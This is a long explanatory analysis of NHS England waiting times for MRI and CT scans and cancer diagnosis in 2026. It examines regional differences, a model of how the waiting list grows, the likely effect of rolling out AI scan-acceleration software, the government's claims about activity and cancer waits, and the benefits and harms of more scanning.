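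The college would prefer the government to invest in AI for administrative work, and cites good results from using it to draft reports. But only 11% of departments use AI for this, and 24% of those said it saved work. England has about 133 trusts with radiology departments and the UK perhaps 160, so that 24% is probably four or five departments.

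## Waits for scans and for cancer diagnosis

At the end of June 2026, 396,182 people in England were waiting for an MRI scan, 18.3% more than a year earlier. According to NHS England, 22.3% of them had waited six weeks or more, up from 15.6%. The CT list grew by 12.2%, but the share waiting that long fell from 10.9% to 9.9%.

| | MRI, June 2025 | MRI, June 2026 | CT, June 2025 | CT, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
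| People waiting | 334,923 | 396,182 | 180,457 | 202,521 |
| Share waiting six weeks or more | 15.6% | 22.3% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Number waiting six weeks or more | about 52,000 | about 88,000 | about 19,700 | about 20,000 |
| Scans done that month | 416,549 | 432,133 | 763,984 | 813,650 |

The share of people on the CT waiting list with a long wait fell because more people on the list had joined recently. The number with a long wait hardly changed, so the fall in share overstates the improvement. For MRI, the number with a long wait rose by about 36,000, or nearly 70%.

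Even so, CT had the smallest share of long waits of the 15 tests that NHS England tracks. People on the CT list had been waiting a median of 1.8 weeks, compared with 2.9 weeks for all 15 tests. These figures cover only the wait so far, so the full wait is longer. None of the tests met the 1% limit in the six-week standard. The NHS last met it for the 15 tests combined in November 2013, and its standard contract for 2025/26 requires only progress towards 5%.

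### Regional differences

Waits vary widely across England. The regional figures for June 2026 are a rough guide to waits for scans, because they cover all 15 tests and CT and MRI patients make up only 31% of the people waiting.

| Region | Waiting six weeks or more | Median wait so far (weeks) | People waiting | Tests done in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of England | 31.1% | 3.6 | 246,724 | 296,305 |
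| Midlands | 29.4% | 3.3 | 389,661 | 498,841 |
| London | 23.0% | 2.8 | 339,025 | 440,881 |
| South East | 22.2% | 2.8 | 283,891 | 403,190 |
| North East and Yorkshire | 21.0% | 2.7 | 272,195 | 377,955 |
| South West | 17.2% | 2.6 | 164,982 | 259,641 |
| North West | 13.3% | 2.4 | 222,263 | 365,837 |

The East of England has 11% more people waiting than the North West but does 19% fewer tests. It also had the largest share of long waits in March 2024, so the problem is not limited to one month. Trusts have told NHS England that broken machines or staff shortages can cause regional differences, and a staff shortage seems more likely than a broken machine to last two years.

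The North West's early start with AI acceleration software can't explain its short waits. The 18 scanners using the software in Jackson and Hutton's study gained an estimated 16,040 appointment slots a year, but the region does over 4 million tests a year.

Within regions, hardly any trust meets the standard. Of the 134 acute trusts that sent figures for June, 129 missed it.

### How the list grows while scanning increases

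The number of people waiting changes like this:

people waiting at the end = people waiting at the start + new requests − scans of people on the list − people who leave without a scan

People leave the waiting list without an NHS scan if, for example, they recover, pay for a private scan or die. The list grows whenever new requests outnumber the people who are scanned or leave without a scan, even if the NHS is doing more scans.

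The MRI waiting list grew by about 61,000 in the year to June 2026. The NHS did about 5.05 million MRI scans in that year, so demand exceeded supply by about 1.2%. The list grew by about 90 patients a year for each MRI scanner, or fewer than two a week. Eight or nine more scanners working at the average NHS rate could have stopped this growth, if nobody had requested more scans because of the extra capacity.

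The true percentage is somewhat higher, because the 5.05 million includes emergency scans and planned follow-up scans for people who were never on the list. If those made up a fifth of the total, the shortfall would be 1.5% of the remaining scans.

The list can grow without anyone waiting longer. If 100,000 people join each week and everyone waits four weeks, 400,000 people are on the list at any time. If 103,000 join each week and the wait stays at four weeks, the list grows to 412,000. MRI activity in April to June 2026 was 3.2% higher than in the same months of 2025, so the list could have grown by about 11,000 without longer waits. The remaining growth of about 50,000 reflects longer waits.

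The backlog is still small compared with the number of scans the NHS does. Scanning the 88,000 people who had waited six weeks or more for an MRI would take about six days at the national rate. But scanners already busy with new patients have little spare time for them, so even a small backlog can last for years.

#### Why demand keeps rising

The Health Foundation, a think tank, found a rise in referrals for treatment, mostly from GPs (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*). Many of those patients need a scan before a consultant can decide what to do. LBC reported that GPs made 286,050 urgent cancer referrals in September 2025, and these patients need tests whether or not they have cancer.

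Cancer is also more common as the population grows and ages. EconoTimes' *England's Cancer Diagnoses Excluding Two Skin Cancer Types Hit a Record 373,574* (2026) covers the figures for 2024. Each of these patients may need several scans to find the cancer, see how far it has spread, and check whether treatment is working and whether the disease has come back.

Changes in medical practice also add to demand, such as the wider use of MRI before prostate biopsies. Extra capacity may encourage more requests for scans, as Sivey and Wen suspected had happened when CDCs opened.

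### Could AI acceleration close the gap?

The government expects a full rollout of AI acceleration software to provide up to 162,000 more MRI scans a year. That is more than twice the 61,000 by which the list grew. If all the software were in place now and demand still exceeded other scanning by the same amount, the list would shrink by about 100,000 a year.

But the rollout will last until 2029. If the software arrives at a steady pace over three years, and demand exceeds all other scanning by 61,000 a year, the software would provide about 243,000 scans against a shortfall of 183,000. The waiting list would keep growing for the first year or so, while few upgrades were in place, but would end up about 60,000 shorter, roughly where it was in June 2025.

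That result depends heavily on demand. If the yearly shortfall were 81,000 instead of 61,000, the list would be no shorter after three years. That extra 20,000 is only 0.4% of the MRI scans the NHS does in a year. The calculation also assumes that the 162,000 scans are all on scanners that don't yet have the software and that hospitals fill every new slot. So AI could plausibly stop the MRI list from growing, but it won't help with the CT list, and it is unlikely to get MRI waits back within the six-week standard without more scanners or longer hours.

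### The announcement's claims about activity and waits

In November the Department of Health and Social Care said that every month of 2026 so far had set a monthly record for diagnostic activity. This must mean that each month beat the same month in earlier years, because April or May 2026, or both, fell below the total for September 2025. The NHS averaged 2.51 million tests a month in April and May, while NHS Providers, which represents trusts, put the September total at 2.52 million.

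Those records also depend on the number of working days in the month. The NHS did 5.4% more tests in June 2026 than in June 2025, but June 2026 had an extra working day. Adjusted for that, the increase was 0.6%, and the number of MRI scans fell by 1.0%. Over the year to June 2026, tests of all kinds rose by 2.3% after the same adjustment.

The department also said that the waiting list for tests had fallen in three of the five months since April. This is little evidence of a downward trend, because the list can fall for a few months and still grow over the year. It also fell slightly between June and September 2025, to 1.72 million, and then rose to 1.92 million by March 2026, the highest since records began, according to NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026). In June 2026 it was still about 1.92 million, 11.1% higher than a year before.

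Comparing different times of year can mislead in the same way. The share of people waiting six weeks or more for any of the 15 tests rose from 20.2% in February 2026 to 24.9% in April, then fell to 23.3% in June. Depending on which two months are compared, waits appear to have either worsened sharply or improved. Comparing June 2026 with June 2025, when the share was 21.3%, is safer.

### Have cancer waits improved?

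The department's third claim, that cancer waits are better than last year, is true for the 62-day standard. EconoTimes' *NHS England's 62-Day Cancer Treatment Rate Falls to 70.7%* (2026) reports that 70.7% of patients started treatment within 62 days in September 2026, based on provisional figures NHS England published on 12 November. The rate was 67.9% a year earlier.

The rate was down from 71.9% in August and below the NHS's 75% target for March 2026. Every trust is now expected to reach 80% by March 2027. The national rate rose by 2.8 percentage points last year. At that pace, it would reach 80% around the start of 2030, but the government has promised 85% by March 2029.

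Results on the 28-day standard for a diagnosis or all-clear have barely changed. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, March 2026* (2026) gives an average of 76.3% for the year to March 2026, compared with 76.4% the year before. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times Statistical Release June 2026 Provider based Provisional* (2026) gives 76.8% for the year to June, up from 76.6%. The government said in November that all three cancer standards had improved on a year earlier, but for the 28-day standard it was comparing against an unusually poor month. The rate in September 2025 was 73.9%, down from 75% in September 2024.

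Monthly results in 2026 have been close to the 80% target. The NHS reached 80.5% in February but fell to 79.4% in March, when the target took effect. The rate fell again to 75.9% in April, and NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times Statistical Release May 2026 Provider based Provisional* (2026) shows that it rose to 79.0% in May.

#### People who do have cancer

The 28-day figure combines patients diagnosed with cancer and patients given the all-clear. NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026) separates the two groups.

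| Suspected cancer | Told within 28 days, cancer found | Told within 28 days, cancer ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 70.0% | 80.7% |
| Breast | 68.6% | 88.3% |
| Upper gastrointestinal | 67.7% | 78.6% |
| Lower gastrointestinal | 56.0% | 68.1% |
| Head and neck | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gynaecological | 37.0% | 69.4% |

People with cancer waited longer than those without it in all six groups. The gap was largest for head and neck cancers, where people without cancer were twice as likely to be told on time whether they had it.

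Across these six groups, only about 5% of the people who got a result had cancer. The combined 28-day figure was 77%, and it would have been 79% if everyone with cancer had got their result on time and 74% if none of them had. A trust can therefore do well on the standard while most of its cancer patients wait more than 28 days.

The standard is also a poor test of the scanners. Nearly half of the results in these six groups were for suspected skin or breast cancer, and most of those patients don't need a CT or MRI scan to find out whether they have cancer. Doctors usually investigate suspected bowel cancer with a camera test, and waits for colonoscopy got longer too. In June 2026, 32.0% of people on the colonoscopy list had waited six weeks or more, up from 26.9% a year earlier. Extra CT and MRI scanners could shorten waits for lung, brain and prostate cancer without changing the national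 28-day figure.

In September 2026, 70.1% of prostate cancer patients started treatment within the 62-day target, but only 60.9% of lung cancer patients did, according to a Guardian analysis cited by EconoTimes. Lung patients often need a CT scan, another type of scan and a biopsy before doctors can choose a treatment, so delays can occur at several points.

#### How the government and analysts read the figures

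A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Social Care said in November that about 290,000 more people had received a timely diagnosis or all-clear in the past year than in the year before the 2024 election. Those people benefited, but when more patients are referred, the number can rise even if the percentage who get a diagnosis or all-clear on time does not.

Independent analysts mostly compare the results with the government's targets and are less positive. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that NHS performance has stabilised under Labour but that the government is unlikely to achieve any of its goals. For planned treatment of all kinds, the Health Foundation expects 92% of patients to start within 35 weeks by the end of this Parliament, rather than the 18 weeks the government has promised.

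Radiotherapy UK, a charity, calculated that hospitals would have to start treating about 24,400 patients a month within 62 days to reach the March 2027 target, up from about 21,500 now. Its chair, Pat Price, blamed shortages of staff and equipment and warned that delays could cost lives. The charity campaigns for more radiotherapy, but its calculation fits the official figures.

The NHS seems to be treating more cancer patients on time but improving far too slowly to meet its targets. Faster scans would help with only part of the 62 days.

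### Do more scans mean earlier diagnosis?

A cancer's stage describes how far it has spread. At stage 1 it is usually small and confined to the organ where it started, and at stage 4 it has spread to distant parts of the body. *Cancer waiting times* (Lowes and Bowles, 2026) explains that doctors are more likely to treat a cancer successfully if they catch it early. For example, about nine in ten people with stage 1 bowel cancer live for at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about one in ten at stage 4.

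The 2019 *NHS Long Term Plan* set a target of finding 75% of cancers at stage 1 or 2 by 2028. NHS England put the share at about 59% for the year to August 2024, nearly three percentage points higher than before the pandemic. The NHS added the 125 scanners over a period that began only five months before the end of that year, so they can't have contributed much to the increase. With roughly 374,000 new cancers a year, each further percentage point would mean about 3,700 more people diagnosed early.

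Many tumours grow over months or years, so cutting a six-week wait for a scan to three weeks will rarely change the stage at which a cancer is diagnosed, though it can matter for fast-growing cancers. The extra capacity seems likely to have a larger effect if doctors use it to scan people who would otherwise not have had a scan until their symptoms got worse.

#### Evidence from trials

The best evidence that CT can save lives comes from lung screening. The US National Lung Screening Trial randomly assigned more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to have either a CT scan or a chest X-ray once a year for three years. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (2011) reported that lung cancer deaths were 20% lower in the CT group, and that about 320 people had to have CT screening to prevent one death from lung cancer.

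Those people were at high risk and had no symptoms. The result supports using CT scanners for the NHS's lung screening programme, but it is much weaker evidence about scanning someone with stomach pain or a mild headache.

Having an MRI before a biopsy helps doctors find significant prostate cancer. In *MRI-Targeted or Standard Biopsy for Prostate-Cancer Diagnosis* (2018), Kasivisvanathan, Rannikko and colleagues randomly assigned 500 men to either a standard biopsy or an MRI, followed by a biopsy only if the MRI looked suspicious. Doctors found significant cancer in 38% of the MRI group and 26% of the standard biopsy group. The trial measured detection, so it cannot show whether the men lived longer.

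#### Evidence on delay

*Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies of more than a million patients. Each four-week delay to surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. These studies measured the wait for treatment after diagnosis, but a long wait for a scan probably also does harm when it postpones treatment.

Studies of waits before diagnosis are harder to interpret because doctors fast-track the sickest patients. Someone coughing up blood may have a CT scan within days and turn out to have advanced cancer, while someone with vague symptoms waits two months and has a small tumour. A simple comparison would then make waiting look good for patients. Researchers have to allow for how ill people were at the start, which hospital records often don't show clearly.

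Survival figures can also mislead through lead-time bias, in which earlier diagnosis makes patients appear to survive longer even if they die no later. For example, a man who will die of cancer in 2032 whatever his doctors do survives for three years after diagnosis if they find it in 2029. If a scan finds it in 2026, he counts as a five-year survivor, even though he dies on the same day. Death rates in the whole population avoid this bias, but they take years to change and depend on treatment as well as diagnosis.

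#### The 125 scanners

The department cited no study showing that the 125 scanners had led to earlier diagnosis. It is too early to know whether they have improved survival, because five-year survival for people scanned in 2025 will not be known until 2030.

Researchers could study cancer stage at diagnosis sooner, by checking whether the share of cancers found at stage 1 or 2 rose faster in areas that gained scanners early than in similar areas that gained them later. Sivey and Wen made this kind of comparison for the number of tests at CDCs. Researchers would need to separate CT from MRI and look at cancers for which scans matter most, such as lung cancer. Breast screening finds many early cancers with mammograms, so including breast cancer could hide the effect of a new CT scanner.

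### The costs of more scanning

#### Incidental findings

A scan often shows something the doctor was not looking for. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018), a review of earlier reviews, found this in about 22% of brain and spine MRI scans and in more than a third of some types of chest CT. Fewer than 5% of the unexpected lumps in the brain were cancer, compared with about a quarter of those in the kidney.

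Some of these discoveries save lives. Many others lead to months of worry and further tests for something harmless, and some of those tests carry risks. The further tests also add to the waiting list. If 5% of the 1.75 million extra CT and MRI scans led to one more scan each, that would add about 88,000 scans a year, more than half the number the government expects from the AI rollout.

Scans also cause false alarms. In the US lung trial, about a quarter of the CT scans showed something suspicious, and over 96% of those turned out not to be cancer. Most people with a false alarm needed only another scan, but some had a biopsy or surgery.

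#### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The patient may then have surgery or radiotherapy with no possible benefit. Doctors can't tell which patients have been overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate the number by comparing how many cancers are diagnosed in screened and unscreened groups over many years.

Estimates of overdiagnosis can change a lot with longer follow-up. An early analysis of the US lung trial suggested that about 18% of the lung cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. The estimate later fell to about 3%, because the group that had X-rays eventually developed nearly as many cancers as the CT group.

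Prostate cancer is a greater concern, since many older men have slow-growing tumours that will never harm them. Using MRI before biopsy can reduce how often doctors find these tumours. In the trial by Kasivisvanathan and colleagues, doctors found insignificant cancers in 9% of the men who had MRI first and in 22% of those who had a standard biopsy. But if easier access to MRI encourages many more men to have a PSA test, the total number of harmless cancers found could still rise.

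#### Radiation from CT

*Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2025) estimated that the 93 million CT examinations done in the US in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or about one for every 900 examinations. At the same rate, the roughly 1.1 million more CT scans that the NHS in England did in 2025/26 than two years earlier would cause about 1,200 cancers over the following decades.

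The number for England could be quite different, because its patients and radiation doses differ from those in America. The estimate also relies on a model, because researchers cannot directly measure the risk at low doses. For someone with a suspected stroke or cancer, the benefit of a CT scan is usually far greater than the risk. The balance is worse for a young person with minor symptoms, because a cancer would have more years to develop and the scan is less likely to find anything serious. MRI avoids this risk, but its longer waiting list may give doctors a reason to order a CT scan instead.
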